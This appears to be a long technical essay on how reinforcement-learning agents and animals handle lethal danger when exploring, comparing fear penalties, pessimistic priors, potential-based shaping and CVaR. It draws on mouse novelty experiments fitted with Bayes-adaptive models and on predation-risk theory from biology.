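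Entering the lethal room is worth 21.2 − 19p, and staying in the familiar place is worth 20. A penalty of C for dying lowers the value of entering to 21.2 − (19 + C)p. Danger affects this value only through the chance of death, p, multiplied by the loss from dying, 19 + C, so raising either one has the same effect.

Suppose one agent believes that p is 4% and loses an extra 19 if it dies. A second agent has no such penalty but believes that p is 8%. Both value entering at 19.68, and both stay out. An observer who sees only this choice can't tell whether an agent has the fear penalty or the more pessimistic belief, which is a problem for anyone fitting such models to mouse behavior.

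In general, a penalty of C has the same effect as multiplying p by 1 + C/19, as long as the product doesn't exceed 1. If the rich room pays 6 a step, entering is worth 39.2 − 19p, so an agent without a penalty enters even when every room that isn't rich is lethal. With a penalty of 19, the agent refuses once p is above about 0.51. At p = 0.6, it values the room at 16.4. For an agent without the penalty to value the room that low, p would have to be 1.2, which is impossible for a probability.

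### What happens as the agent learns and its prospects change

The two agents start to differ when evidence arrives. Suppose the first agent's 4% comes from a tally of one death in 25 entries, and the second agent's 8% from a tally of two in 25. Both then watch 100 other animals enter rooms of the same kind, and four of the animals die. The second agent's estimate falls to 4.8%, so it now values entering at about 20.3 and goes in. The first agent's estimate was already right and stays at 4%, so its penalty still keeps it out. Entering at a 4% risk is worth 20.44, so the penalty leaves this agent 0.44 worse off, and no amount of further evidence will change that.

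A penalty for dying at least matters less when the agent learns that death is unlikely, while a penalty for entering any unfamiliar room matters just as much as before. With an entry penalty of 1.5, the agent values a new room at 19.7 even if it knows the room can't hurt it, so it never finds out whether the room is rich.

A fixed penalty also ignores how much the agent has to lose. The implicit charge for certain death is the value of the life ahead, which is 9 for an agent with a discount factor of 0.90 and 99 for one with a discount factor of 0.99. Adding the same penalty of 19 to both has very different effects:

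| Discount factor | Implicit charge for certain death | Accepted risk, no penalty | Accepted risk, penalty of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 6.3% | 3.2% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 9.3% | 7.8% |

The penalty cuts the risk an agent accepts by about two thirds if it is short-lived, but by only a sixth if it is long-lived. An old animal with little future to protect would therefore be the most timid relative to what it stands to lose. The penalty would also need rescaling whenever food became richer or poorer, whereas the future reward lost by dying adjusts automatically.

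Finally, a penalty still affects choices after the agent fully understands the danger. Suppose a room kills a quarter of those who enter, at random on the first step, and gives survivors a reward of 1.5 per step forever. An agent that knows this values entering at 22.5 and should go in. With a penalty of 19 for dying, it values entering at 17.75 and stays out. That is the right choice if the designer counts the agent's death as a loss of 19 on top of the lost reward. If the designer added the penalty only because the agent didn't initially know that rooms could be lethal, the penalty is no longer needed.

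### Penalties as corrections to a learner's first estimates

Lidayan and colleagues' theory of added rewards treats most penalties as having exactly that purpose. Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a situation in a BAMDP into two parts:

$$V^*(s,b)=\underbrace{V^*(s,b)-V^*(s,b_0)}_{\text{value of information}}+\underbrace{V^*(s,b_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}$$

Here b is the agent's current belief and b₀ is its prior. The value of opportunity is the value state s would have if the agent had learned nothing yet. It includes the implicit penalty of 19p, which lowers the value of being in the room before the agent has seen what kind of room it is.

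Their "value of information" is narrower than the one used so far, because it measures how one particular piece of news changes the agent's prospects. Suppose p is 5% and standing at the door is worth 20.25 under the prior. A sign showing that the room is rich raises this to 30, so the information is worth 9.75. A sign showing that the room is lethal lowers it to 20, so by this definition the information is worth −0.25, even though it has saved the agent's life. The average over everything a perfectly reliable sign might show is 1.75, which is the ordinary value of information.

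The split allows Lidayan and colleagues to sort the rewards that designers add to learning programs by the kind of mistake they correct:

| Effect on the agent | Examples |
|---|---|
| Attracts it to information | Rewards for failed predictions, rarely visited states, varied actions, new skills or reduced uncertainty |
| Attracts it to states it undervalues | Rewards for nearing a goal, reaching a subgoal or keeping a ball |
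| Attracts it to both | Optimism bonuses, rewards for completing a necessary subtask for the first time |
| Repels it from states it overvalues | Penalties for surprise, for costly information or for bending a joint too far |
| Attracts it to information and repels it from overvalued states | Empowerment, information capture |

Fear terms are repulsive signals. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a penalty for surprise in a driverless car near an erratic driver. The car could learn of the danger from its own accidents, but the penalty makes it back away before it has any. The same penalty fails for a driverless taxi in Times Square if it counts the changing adverts as surprises, because the taxi would take needless detours around a safe and popular destination. The penalty would have to cover only surprises that could cause accidents, such as the movements of other vehicles.

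Empowerment, in the last row, rewards an agent for being in states where its actions have varied and predictable effects. In experiments that Lidayan and colleagues describe, it led agents to avoid predators and to barricade themselves against flowing lava, even in a tiny corner. They attribute this to the repulsive half of the signal, since the reward is low once a predator has caught the agent and nothing it does has a predictable effect. The behavior looks like fear, although nobody listed predators or lava as dangerous.

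On this account, a fear term supplies a part of the prior that the designer couldn't build in. Its right size then depends on how far the learner's first estimates are from the truth, and is zero once those estimates are accurate.

### A fear term that leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers rarely know when a learner's estimates have become accurate, so it would help to have a fear term that does no lasting harm. A theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 shows what form it must take. The designer chooses a potential φ, a number expressing how desirable each state is, and adds this reward to every move from state s to state s′:

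$$F=\gamma\,\phi(s')-\phi(s)$$

Rewards of this kind never change which policies are optimal. In the discounted sum over a whole life, every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and the total is −φ of the starting state whatever the agent does.

For example, suppose the potential is −10 at the edge of an icy cliff and 0 elsewhere, with a discount factor of 0.95. Stepping up to the edge brings an added reward of −9.5, and stepping away on the next move brings +10, which is worth 9.5 after one step of discounting. The two cancel, as fear and the relief that follows always do when fear takes this form. If the agent lingers, it gets 0.5 for each extra step at the edge, which makes up for receiving the 10 later.

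The agent has to get back the 9.5 it lost even if it dies. If death also has a potential of −10, a dead agent would have to receive 0.5 a step forever, which adds up to 9.5 after discounting. Most training programs stop counting rewards when the agent dies, so it never gets the 9.5 back, and the loss becomes an ordinary penalty for dying. Lidayan and colleagues handle a similar problem in episodes that end early by giving the agent all the remaining added rewards on the final step.

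They also extend the theorem to BAMDPs, where the potential can depend on everything the agent has seen. They prove that an added reward is guaranteed to leave Bayes-optimal behaviour unchanged if and only if it has this form. To prove the "only if" half, they construct, for any other added reward, a small problem in which it makes the agent choose wrongly. An ordinary penalty for danger doesn't have this form, so it makes the agent choose wrongly in some environment, though perhaps not one the agent will ever meet.

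One of their experiments shows how a reward that discourages exploration can do harm. They trained a program to play short games of ten pulls on two arms, one paying out 90% of the time and the other 10%. Early in training, the program tried both arms too often, so they rewarded it for pulling whichever arm had paid out first. When they added this as a plain reward, the program stuck to that arm even when it was the 10% one, and never reached the best possible score. When they used the same count as a potential instead, the program learned faster than it did with no added reward and still reached the best strategy.

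Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, connects this form directly with prior beliefs. Many learning programs store a Q-value, an estimate of the return that will follow, for each action in each state. Wiewiora proves that a learner with potential-based rewards makes exactly the same updates as one without them whose initial Q-values equal the potential. The two also behave identically under a broad range of rules for choosing actions. For these learners, a fear potential of −10 at the cliff's edge is equivalent to a pessimistic first estimate of −10 there.

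Neither of these equivalent learners has a model that predicts where a step leads, so both must step up to the edge once before the low value there makes that step look bad. This is too late if the first visit is lethal. For the learner to start turning back earlier, the potential would have to fall gradually over the safe ground leading to the edge.

Two later papers qualify the result. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) notes that the exact equivalence requires unrealistically strict conditions, including that both learners have the same sequence of experiences. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows on a 25 × 25 grid that the benefit of a potential depends on the learner's initial Q-values, even when the potential is the true value of every state. A designer who adds a fear potential without checking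 those initial values may therefore get little benefit from it.

### Conditional value at risk as a distorted belief

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return within the worst fraction α of outcomes, is a danger term that changes the objective instead of the rewards. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) writes this as an ordinary average with altered probabilities:

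$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\sum_i w_i\,P_i\,J_i$$

Here J_i is the return from outcome i and P_i is its true probability. The weight w_i is 1/α for outcomes inside the worst fraction α, zero for better ones, and in between for an outcome that lies partly inside. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, show that the same quantity is the expected return under the worst errors the agent's model could contain, within a fixed limit on total error.

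Suppose a room has a 5% chance of killing an entrant with a rockfall on the first step, and otherwise gives a reward of 1.5 per step forever. On average, entering is worth 28.5. An agent that uses CVaR with α at 0.1 considers only the worst tenth of outcomes. Half of these are deaths, worth 0, and half are survivals, worth 30, so it values entering at 15 and stays in the familiar place. An agent that maximises expected return but believes the rockfall kills half of all entrants also values entering at 15. In this choice, CVaR has the same effect as raising the probability of death from 5% to 50%.

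Suppose both agents then watch 1,000 other animals enter and 50 of them die. If the pessimist's belief came from a tally of five deaths in ten, its estimate of the risk of death falls to about 5.4%, so it values entering at about 28.4 and goes in. The CVaR agent already believed the correct figure of 5%, and the evidence confirms it. It will keep multiplying that 5% by ten however much it learns, so it never enters.

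If the 5% came from ignorance about one particular room, a sign at the door could remove that ignorance, and the CVaR agent would then enter a safe room like any other agent. Rigter proposes maximising CVaR in a BAMDP so that a single objective accounts for the risk from both ignorance and chance.

CVaR can also produce choices that no fixed belief would. Suppose that exactly one of two rooms is lethal and the other gives a reward of 3 per step indefinitely, which is worth 60. Any prior must give at least one room at least a 50% chance of being safe. Entering that room is worth at least 30, so an agent that maximises expected return goes in. With even odds and α at 0.5, the CVaR agent values each room at zero and enters neither. It values each room as if that room were the lethal one, which no single prior can do for both rooms because only one of them is lethal.

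### When the agent can't plan well enough

So far the comparison favours the prior, which responds to evidence and scales with the agent's prospects. But this assumes the agent can work out what its prior implies, which is rarely feasible. Sorg and colleagues note that changing the rewards can greatly alter behaviour with little computation. In their cave with the wumpus, every method had the same correct prior, but the best scored almost three times as much as the worst, so a correct belief about danger isn't enough when the planner can't use it properly.

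That experiment is stronger evidence for adding rewards in general than for adding a fear term. The best-scoring method used a reward that attracted the agent to uncertainty, and none of the methods compared penalized danger.

Someone who thinks a good prior is sufficient can reply that a term of this kind is a summary of calculations the planner has skipped. In the earlier example of the room with the gas leak, a planner looking ten steps ahead enters because it values entering at 12.0 and staying out at 8.0. If being inside has a potential of −10, the discounted potential at the end of the search lowers the value of entering by about 6.0, to about 6.0, and the planner stays out. The potential doesn't change the choice of a planner that looks ahead without limit.

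A potential below about −6.7 is enough to keep the short-sighted planner out. But the designer had to know about the gas to choose that number, so the information still comes from someone's belief about the danger. The guarantee for short-sighted planners is also weak. Lidayan and colleagues bound how much such a planner can lose when it uses a potential. For this room and a ten-step search, the bound is about 46, which is more than the total value of the best possible life, 30. The bound falls below 3 only when the planner looks 64 steps ahead.

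Limited planning is thus a good reason to add a fear term, and to remove it if planning improves. It is not a reason to prefer a plain penalty to a potential.

### When nobody can write the prior into the network

Another practical argument, from Lidayan and colleagues, is that it can be hard to program prior knowledge into a neural network before it starts learning, while adding a reward is easy. Networks also forget what they have learned. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns Q-values from a store of past experience. Once the network learns to avoid a catastrophe, new examples stop arriving and the old ones eventually drop out of the store. The network then drifts back towards the behaviour that caused the catastrophe. A large negative reward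 doesn't help, because the network forgets the penalty too.

They demonstrate this with a game in which a player on a hill earns more reward for standing higher but dies by going over the top. The DQN quickly learned to stop in time, but with further training it collapsed into always walking uphill, and it kept dying periodically.

Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which works as follows:

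1. After each catastrophe, the program puts the last few states before it into a permanent store of dangerous states, and the earlier ones into a store of safe states.
2. The fear model trains on equal numbers from both stores and learns to estimate the chance that a state will soon lead to catastrophe.
3. The program multiplies this estimate by a constant λ and subtracts the result from the value that the main network is learning to predict.

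On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. Lipton and colleagues also tried showing the ordinary DQN its catastrophes more often, but this didn't help. Fear raised the score in all three Atari games they tested, but in Seaquest, where the player shoots fish under water, agents with a fear model died about as often as those without one. Lipton and colleagues suggest that these agents may have found it worthwhile to trade lives for points.

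They also prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1, adding the fear term lowers the average reward per step by at most λε if the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in dangerous states. For the Atari games λ was 0.5, so with ε at 1% the loss is at most 0.005. On the hill λ was 40, so the same 1% allows a loss of 0.4. If ε were 2.5% there, the bound would be 1, which would allow the agent to lose all its reward.

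Several later papers keep the basic design. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) uses a learned fear reward to deter an agent from fatal states, and changing the reward's threshold produces avoidance that resembles anxiety. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) stores unsafe states in a "flashbulb memory" and penalizes the agent more when its current state is more similar to one of them. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a driving program a fear signal and keeps the signal's average level within a tolerable range. It also penalizes safety violations heavily enough that any drive with a violation scores below any safe drive.

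A penalty large enough to rank every fatal life below every safe one doesn't rule out taking risks. If rewards lie between 0 and 1.5 a step and a fatal mistake comes within 20 steps, a penalty of about 54 is enough to produce that ranking. An agent with that penalty would still enter the lethal room when p is below about 1.6%, because it compares averages over possible lives.

The opposing argument is that the fear model is mostly a belief. It outputs a probability of catastrophe, which is learned from evidence and protected from forgetting. An exact Bayesian agent would already have such a probability and would never forget it. Only the constant λ, which the designer sets by hand, is a separate danger term. If the program used the probability to predict when its rewards will stop, it could weigh danger against gain without λ. Training a network across many worlds, some of them lethal, is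 another way to give it a prior.

This reply is convincing about what the fear model does, but both substitutes have limits. Training worlds can leave out a rare danger, and a fear model learns about a danger only after the agent has encountered it. An agent with a single life can therefore use a fear model only if someone else has supplied examples of catastrophes.

### When the danger lies outside the prior

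A prior can't protect against a danger it leaves out, and designers can't list every way a capable agent might go wrong. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, propose an agent for this situation. It considers the worlds it currently finds most probable, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, and follows the plan with the highest worst-case expected return across those worlds. Because this agent hardly explores, it sometimes defers to a mentor, and does so more readily when the mentor might earn much more than the agent's own worst-case return.

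Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened before, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. With β high enough, the agent probably never causes E for the first time. The probability that this holds for its whole life is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world. The proof imagines a second world that is identical to the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever, and c_E is the prior probability of this second world divided by that of the true one. As with the dogmatic prior, no evidence can lower this ratio until E happens. If β is high enough to keep the second world on the agent's list, any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero. The agent chooses something else or asks the mentor.

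The designers don't have to describe E or even be able to recognise it. Like Mentee, the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

A defender of priors can point out that the theorem relies on one, since the imaginary world in which E is fatal must have some prior probability. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world that a program can simulate within certain limits of time and memory. An agent that maximises expected return gives such an improbable world very little weight, whereas their pessimistic agent can reject a plan because of it.

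The veto requires so much pessimism that it can also block harmless actions. Suppose the true world has a prior probability of 1%, and the world where E is fatal is a thousandth as probable. To be 95% sure of never causing E, the agent needs β to be about 0.9999995. At that level it also has to guard against every other imaginary disaster of similar probability, including ones attached to harmless novelties such as using a new kind of ladder. Cohen and Hutter say that the purpose of pessimism is to discourage novelty, and the theorem applies to good and bad events alike. They suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which raises the probability of the true world and allows a lower β. They also acknowledge that the agent is intractable except with very simple sets of worlds.

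Neither method protects against an event that is harmless in every world in the prior. To guard against such events, the agent needs a rule about unfamiliarity itself, such as asking for help whenever a situation is unlike those it has seen.

### When others would suffer the harm

Bayes-optimal exploration implicitly penalizes danger only by the reward that the agent itself would lose. Lipton and colleagues mention self-driving cars that hit pedestrians and household robots that injure children, and an agent may lose little or no reward in such accidents.

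Suppose a delivery robot has a future worth 20 and can gain 0.5 by taking a shortcut that carries a 1% chance of injuring someone. If the robot would keep working after an injury, its expected loss from one is zero. It takes the shortcut even if it is certain that someone will be hurt, so no prior about the danger can make it stop. If its owners would scrap it after an injury, its expected loss is 0.2, which is less than the gain, so it still takes the shortcut. If the injury does 1,000 of harm in the same units, the expected harm is 10, or 20 times the gain.

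When the robot would be scrapped, an exaggerated belief about the risk of injury could replace the missing cost. The robot would have to believe an injury was 51% likely for the shortcut to have its full expected cost of 10.2. It would then be wrong about every street it used, and it would lose the belief after a few months of uneventful deliveries.

The better answer is that the robot's reward function is incomplete. If its designers care about pedestrians, the reward should count injuries as well as deliveries, and a planner with accurate beliefs will then avoid the shortcut without a separate danger term. Subtracting 1,000 for an injury looks the same in the program whether the number is meant to measure the harm or to make the robot timid. It is a danger term only when it is set higher than the harm to make the robot timid.

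Choosing a numerical penalty for an injury is hard, and some designers prefer to limit its probability instead. A limit also implies a penalty, but one that varies with the gain at stake. Suppose a robot may accept at most a 0.01% chance of injury. If it turns down a gain of 0.5 because the risk is slightly higher than that, it acts as if the penalty for an injury were about 5,000. If it turns down a gain of 5 at the same risk, it acts as if the penalty were about 50,000. Someone who favours a full reward function would call this inconsistency an error. A defender of limits can accept it, on the grounds that a more profitable delivery doesn't justify putting pedestrians in more danger.

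## Evidence from animals facing novelty

A mouse that finds a new object in a familiar place faces much the same choice as the agent outside the lethal room. The object might be useful, worthless or dangerous, and the mouse has to approach it to find out. Experiments on this choice show how cautious animals are, and models fitted to the results show how much of that caution beliefs alone can explain.

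### Mice and an unfamiliar object

In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022) let 26 mice get used to an open arena for two days, then put a new object in it and filmed the mice on four more days. The object provided no food and did not hurt the mice.

In the first ten minutes, every mouse approached the object nose first with its tail behind, which Akiti and colleagues interpret as assessing the risk. Some mice later came close with their tails exposed, while others never did. The exposed tail is a sign that a mouse has stopped assessing the object and started to engage with it.

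These differences were consistent across days. The time a mouse spent near the object on the first day correlated at 0.87 with the time it spent there on the second day and at 0.66 with the time on the fourth. It did not correlate significantly with the time the mouse had spent in the same spot before the object arrived, so the mice differed in how they reacted to the object, not in how much they liked that part of the arena.

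Akiti and colleagues also compared nine mice that met a new object with nine that met a familiar object in an unexpected place. Both groups kept their tails behind them at first, but the mice with the familiar object soon exposed their tails and spent more time near it. Surprise alone was therefore enough to trigger the cautious approach, but an unknown object made it last longer.

The experiment also tested the role of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Some dopamine neurons project to the tail of the striatum, the rearmost part of a region that helps to select actions. Akiti and colleagues destroyed these neurons in 17 mice and gave 17 others a sham operation. The mice without the neurons still kept their tails behind them when they first approached the object, but they later exposed their tails more often and spent more time near the object than the sham group did. In 15 mice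 with a dopamine sensor, those that released more dopamine in the tail of the striatum took longer to expose their tails. These results are good evidence that the dopamine causes some of the later caution, though apparently not the first careful approach.

### Threat values that start high

Akiti and colleagues explain the behaviour with temporal-difference learning, which moves each prediction towards the one that follows it. Their simulated mouse learns how threatening each point on the way to the object is. The threat value at the object starts out positive and depends on how physically striking the object is. The mouse stays away if the predicted threat on the approach exceeds a fixed threshold.

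For example, suppose the threat value starts at 10 at the object and 0 on the approach. On each visit, the value on the approach moves a tenth of the way towards the value at the object, and the value at the object moves a tenth of the way towards zero because nothing bad happens. The value on the approach rises to about 3.9 by the ninth visit before it starts to fall.

If the threshold is 3, the mouse stops visiting after its fifth visit, when the threat value on the approach reaches 3.3, so it never learns that the object is harmless. If a mouse starts with a threat value of 7 at the object, the value on the approach never exceeds 2.7, and the mouse keeps visiting until the threat value fades. A modest difference in starting values can make one mouse bold and another avoid the object permanently.

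The model also tracks how uncertain the threat estimate is, and the simulated mouse assesses risk while that uncertainty is high. This explains the short cautious phase with a familiar object, whose threat value has already faded.

A starting threat value resembles a prior, but it combines the probability of harm with its severity, which a Bayes-adaptive agent keeps separate. A value of 5 could represent a 10% chance of losing 50 or a 50% chance of losing 10. The model therefore can't show whether a timid mouse expects danger more often or minds it more. The fixed threshold is also a danger term, because the simulated mouse doesn't weigh the threat against possible gains.

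Akiti and colleagues found that another model could produce similar behaviour. In that model, dopamine signals how striking the object is, and the mouse avoids the object when the signal is too strong.

### A Bayes-adaptive model of the same mice

Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, modelled the same 26 mice as planners with beliefs about danger. They simplified the arena to four states. The nest state represents everywhere away from the object. Two states at the object represent cautious approach, with the tail behind, and confident approach, with the tail exposed. A retreat state leads back to the nest.

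The simulated mouse's model also includes a predator that doesn't exist. In this model, the predator may detect the mouse while it is at the object, and the mouse then either escapes to the nest or dies. A cautious approach gives the mouse a better chance of escape but less information about the object than a confident one. The chance of detection is the same for both.

Each visit lasts two, three or four turns. The chance of detection rises with the length of the visit, as though a predator were gathering evidence about where the mouse was, and it resets when the mouse returns to the nest. The hazard on turn τ of a visit is

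$$h_\tau=1-\prod_{j=2}^{\tau}(1-\theta_j)$$

where θ_j is the extra risk that turn j adds. The first turn adds none. The mouse doesn't know the other values, so it has a Beta belief about each one, like the belief about an unknown hazard in the bandit examples. A safe visit of three turns adds one survival to the tallies for turns two and three but leaves the tally for turn four unchanged. The update is this simple only because no predator ever appears.

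The next table shows that two mice with the same initial estimates can learn at very different speeds. Both estimate that the second turn adds a risk of 25% and the third a risk of 20%. The flexible mouse's estimates come from tallies of 1 detection in 4 and 1 in 5, and the inflexible mouse's from 25 in 100 and 20 in 100.

| Mouse and turn | Hazard at first | After 10 safe visits of two turns | After 10 more of three turns |
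|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible, turn 2 | 25% | 7% | 4% |
| Flexible, turn 3 | 40% | 26% | 11% |
| Inflexible, turn 2 | 25% | 23% | 21% |
| Inflexible, turn 3 | 40% | 38% | 35% |

Surviving short visits makes longer ones look safer, so the simulated mice gradually stay longer. But a mouse that always leaves after two turns learns nothing about the risk that the third turn adds, and its estimate of the hazard on that turn can never fall below 20%.

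### A bonus that drains and refills

A fully Bayesian mouse would approach the object because it might be rewarding. Computing the value of that possibility would have made the model much harder to solve, so Shen and Dayan used an exploration bonus instead. The mouse starts with a pool of bonus and collects a fixed share of what is left on each turn at the object. The pool also refills at a steady rate, as if the mouse were forgetting what it had learned or thought the object might have changed.

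With a pool of 11, for example, the first confident turn yields 1.1 and the first cautious turn about 0.98. A pool of 22 yields the same at first but drains half as fast, so the mouse visits often for longer. Once the pool is low, the mouse has to wait in the nest until the pool refills enough to make another visit worth the risk. If the pool is 1 short of that level and refills by 0.1 a turn, the wait lasts ten turns, or five minutes in the model.

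The model handles danger more exactly. Its planner calculates how a safe visit now would make later visits more attractive, so the model has no separate bonus for learning about the hazard. The planner searches five steps ahead, enough to cover the longest visit.

The planner can also be risk-averse. Shen and Dayan use nested CVaR, which gives bad outcomes more weight at every step instead of once over the whole return. The parameter α is 1 for an agent that maximises expected return and lower for a more risk-averse one.

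Suppose the chance of detection is 20% and the chance of dying once detected is 30%, which gives a 6% chance of death. With α at 0.5, the planner doubles both chances, to 40% and 60%, and acts as though the chance of death were 24%. A mouse with α at 1 would act the same way if it believed the chance of detection was 80% and the chance of dying once detected was still 30%.

### Brave, intermediate and timid mice

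Shen and Dayan divided the mice into three groups. The twelve brave mice moved on to confident approaches, visited often for a while and then visited less. The five intermediate mice also made confident approaches, but these didn't decline. The nine timid mice never made a confident approach.

For each mouse, Shen and Dayan simulated the model with many parameter settings and kept those that best reproduced a few summary statistics, such as the average length of visits and the time of the first confident approach. The fitted hazards for the second turn were fairly similar across all the mice, averaging 28% in the timid group and 22% in the brave one. The timid mice's fits had higher and less flexible hazard estimates for later turns, as well as lower values of α.

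The simulated timid mice make short, cautious visits that barely change their beliefs, and the bonus pool runs low before they have gathered enough evidence to stay longer. They then stay mostly in the nest and return occasionally, when the pool has refilled. The real timid mice also kept returning, which Akiti and colleagues did not address in their account. Shen and Dayan's model predicts that even the most timid mouse would eventually approach with confidence, but the experiment was too short to check this.

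A pessimistic prior kept the agent out of the harmless room in the same way, but these mice lost no reward by staying away because the object offered none. The experiment therefore can't show which mice had the better prior for life outside the laboratory.

The model cannot account for a few mice that shortened their visits late in the experiment, because visits in the model can only get longer. It is also a poor fit for mice whose visits suddenly went from very short to very long.

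### Pessimistic beliefs or risk aversion

Shen and Dayan could not tell from the mice's behaviour whether they had pessimistic beliefs or were averse to risk. A high expected hazard with mild risk aversion fitted the same mouse's behaviour about as well as a lower expected hazard with strong risk aversion. Beliefs and danger terms were therefore interchangeable in these animal data, as they were in the lethal room.

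The model fitted the full range of behaviour just as well when it was simplified so that every mouse maximised expected return and only the hazard priors varied. It did not when every mouse had the same hazard prior and α varied instead.

Some mice made cautious visits of two turns and then confident visits of three, while others went from two turns to four. Lowering α in a mouse of the second kind delays its confident visits and eventually prevents them, but never makes it settle on three. To settle on three, a mouse has to believe that the fourth turn is especially dangerous.

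A planner that maximises expected return can, with a suitable prior, behave like each of the 26 mice at the level of detail the model covers. This is the most direct evidence from animals that caution can arise without a separate danger term, but it is weaker than it sounds, for several reasons.

Shen and Dayan mention both comparisons without showing the results, so readers can't judge how close the fits were. The comparison also favours priors. The full model uses nine adjustable parameters per mouse, six of them for the hazard prior, to match only four or five summary figures. Fixing α leaves eight parameters, while fixing the hazard prior leaves three. A fairer test would vary one feature of the prior, such as its overall level, and compare that with varying α. The three-turn mice would still count against α, because that example concerns the pattern of behaviour, not the number of parameters.

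The model represents the urge to approach as a bonus. If the size of that bonus is wrong, the fitted hazards will be wrong too, because the model treats each visit as the result of a balance between bonus and hazard. A mouse with little interest in objects could therefore be mistaken for one that expects predators.

Finally, Shen and Dayan set the penalty for dying by hand and did not try other values. A planner that looks five steps ahead can't add up everything a mouse would lose by dying, so the penalty has to include the later losses. It could also include an extra amount beyond those losses, and the fits couldn't detect it. The risk-neutral fits therefore show that the mice's behavior can be explained without CVaR, but they don't rule out a separate danger term.

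The results for mice that met a familiar object also need careful interpretation. Shen and Dayan fitted nine such mice and classed eight as brave. These eight had lower fitted hazard priors than the brave mice that met a new object, as one would expect, but also higher fitted values of α. If α measured a lasting trait, familiarity with an object shouldn't change it. The fitting may instead have attributed part of a difference in belief to α, though Shen and Dayan say they can't verify whether α really differed.

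### Experiments that could separate them

One possible experiment is to force the mouse to stay near the object long enough to learn that it is safe. Shen and Dayan's model predicts that the mouse would then switch to confident approach sooner. If a timid mouse remained just as cautious after hundreds of safe encounters, its caution would be hard to explain by a belief about predators, unless the belief was extremely inflexible.

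But forced exposure to a harmless object doesn't distinguish a pessimistic prior from CVaR. Once the expected hazard is close to zero, multiplying it by two or even five makes little difference, so a mouse with either should become bold. Shen and Dayan point out that risk aversion continues to affect behaviour after learning has levelled off. To detect that lasting effect, the experiment needs a real risk that the mouse can survive.

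Suppose the object blows a puff of air at the mouse on 10% of visits and offers enough water to justify a risk of up to 15%. As in the rockfall example, a pessimistic mouse would learn the true risk after enough forced visits and go for the water, but a mouse with α at 0.5 would still stay away because it would treat the true 10% risk as 20%.

An extra penalty for air puffs would also persist after learning, so a mouse that hated puffs could look like a risk-averse one. Changing the odds would distinguish them. If half the visits brought a puff and half brought water, a risk-averse mouse with α at 0.5 would weigh only the worst half of outcomes, which would all be puffs, so no amount of water would tempt it. A mouse with an extra penalty for puffs would still go if the reward were large enough.

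Destroying the dopamine neurons also leaves the question open because, in Shen and Dayan's terms, dopamine in the tail of the striatum might set the hazard prior or the cost of an attack, and reducing either would make a mouse braver. Repeating the air-puff experiment on mice with and without these neurons could help distinguish the two. If the neurons affect only the prior, the groups should behave alike after enough experience of the same risk.

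### How wary prey ought to be

Biologists have also studied how an animal should behave when it can't measure danger exactly. Predation varies across places and over time, so prey tend to be good at assessing the current risk (Luttbeg and Blumstein, 2020). In *Assessing predation risk*, Welton, McNamara and Houston (2003) treat this as a problem of Bayesian updating in which the animal must trade off gathering information against predation. They consider both optimal behaviour and rules of thumb.

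Planning can be hard to distinguish from a fixed reflex. Suppose an animal hides after an alarm, thinks there is an 80% chance that a predator is outside, and knows that a predator has a 20% chance of leaving at each step. If it comes out once the chance that a predator is outside falls below 10%, it waits ten steps. An observer who saw this after every alarm might conclude that the animal had a fixed reflex to hide for ten steps. The difference would appear if the animal were hungry enough to accept a risk of up to 20%. A planner would then come out after seven steps, while an animal with a fixed reflex would still wait for ten.

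Abrams (1994), in *Should prey overestimate the risk of predation*, models foragers that risk more attacks the harder they search for food. If underestimating the risk reduces fitness less than overestimating it, foragers with imperfect information should behave as though the risk were lower than it is. If underestimating it reduces fitness more, they should behave as though the risk were higher.

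When animals must trade off the risk of starving against the risk of being eaten, they should usually underestimate predation risk if the third derivative of the curve relating starvation to predation risk is positive, and overestimate it if the derivative is negative, provided that the uncertainty isn't too large. The third derivative measures how the curve's bend changes along its length. Abrams finds that it can be positive or negative for plausible curves. Bouskila and colleagues replied in *Prey under stochastic conditions should probably overestimate predation risk* (1995), and Abrams defended his analysis in *Overestimation Versus Underestimation of Predation Risk* (1995).

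McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2012) show in *It is optimal to be optimistic about survival* that an animal that can't reliably estimate its risk of death should act as if the risk were lower than the average for its species. To see how this can happen, suppose half of all environments have a hazard of 2% per step and half have 18%. An animal lives for 50 steps on average in the first kind and about 5.6 in the second, so its overall life expectancy is about 28 steps. A known hazard of 3.6% would give the same life expectancy, although the average hazard is 10%.

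Expecting to live longer can make an animal more careful. Suppose a burrow offers one extra meal worth 2 steps of ordinary food but carries a 10% chance of death. An animal that expects to live for 28 more steps would lose an average of 2.8 steps of food by entering, so it should stay out. If it planned with the average hazard of 10% per step, it would expect to live for only 10 more steps, estimate the loss at 1 step of food, and go in.

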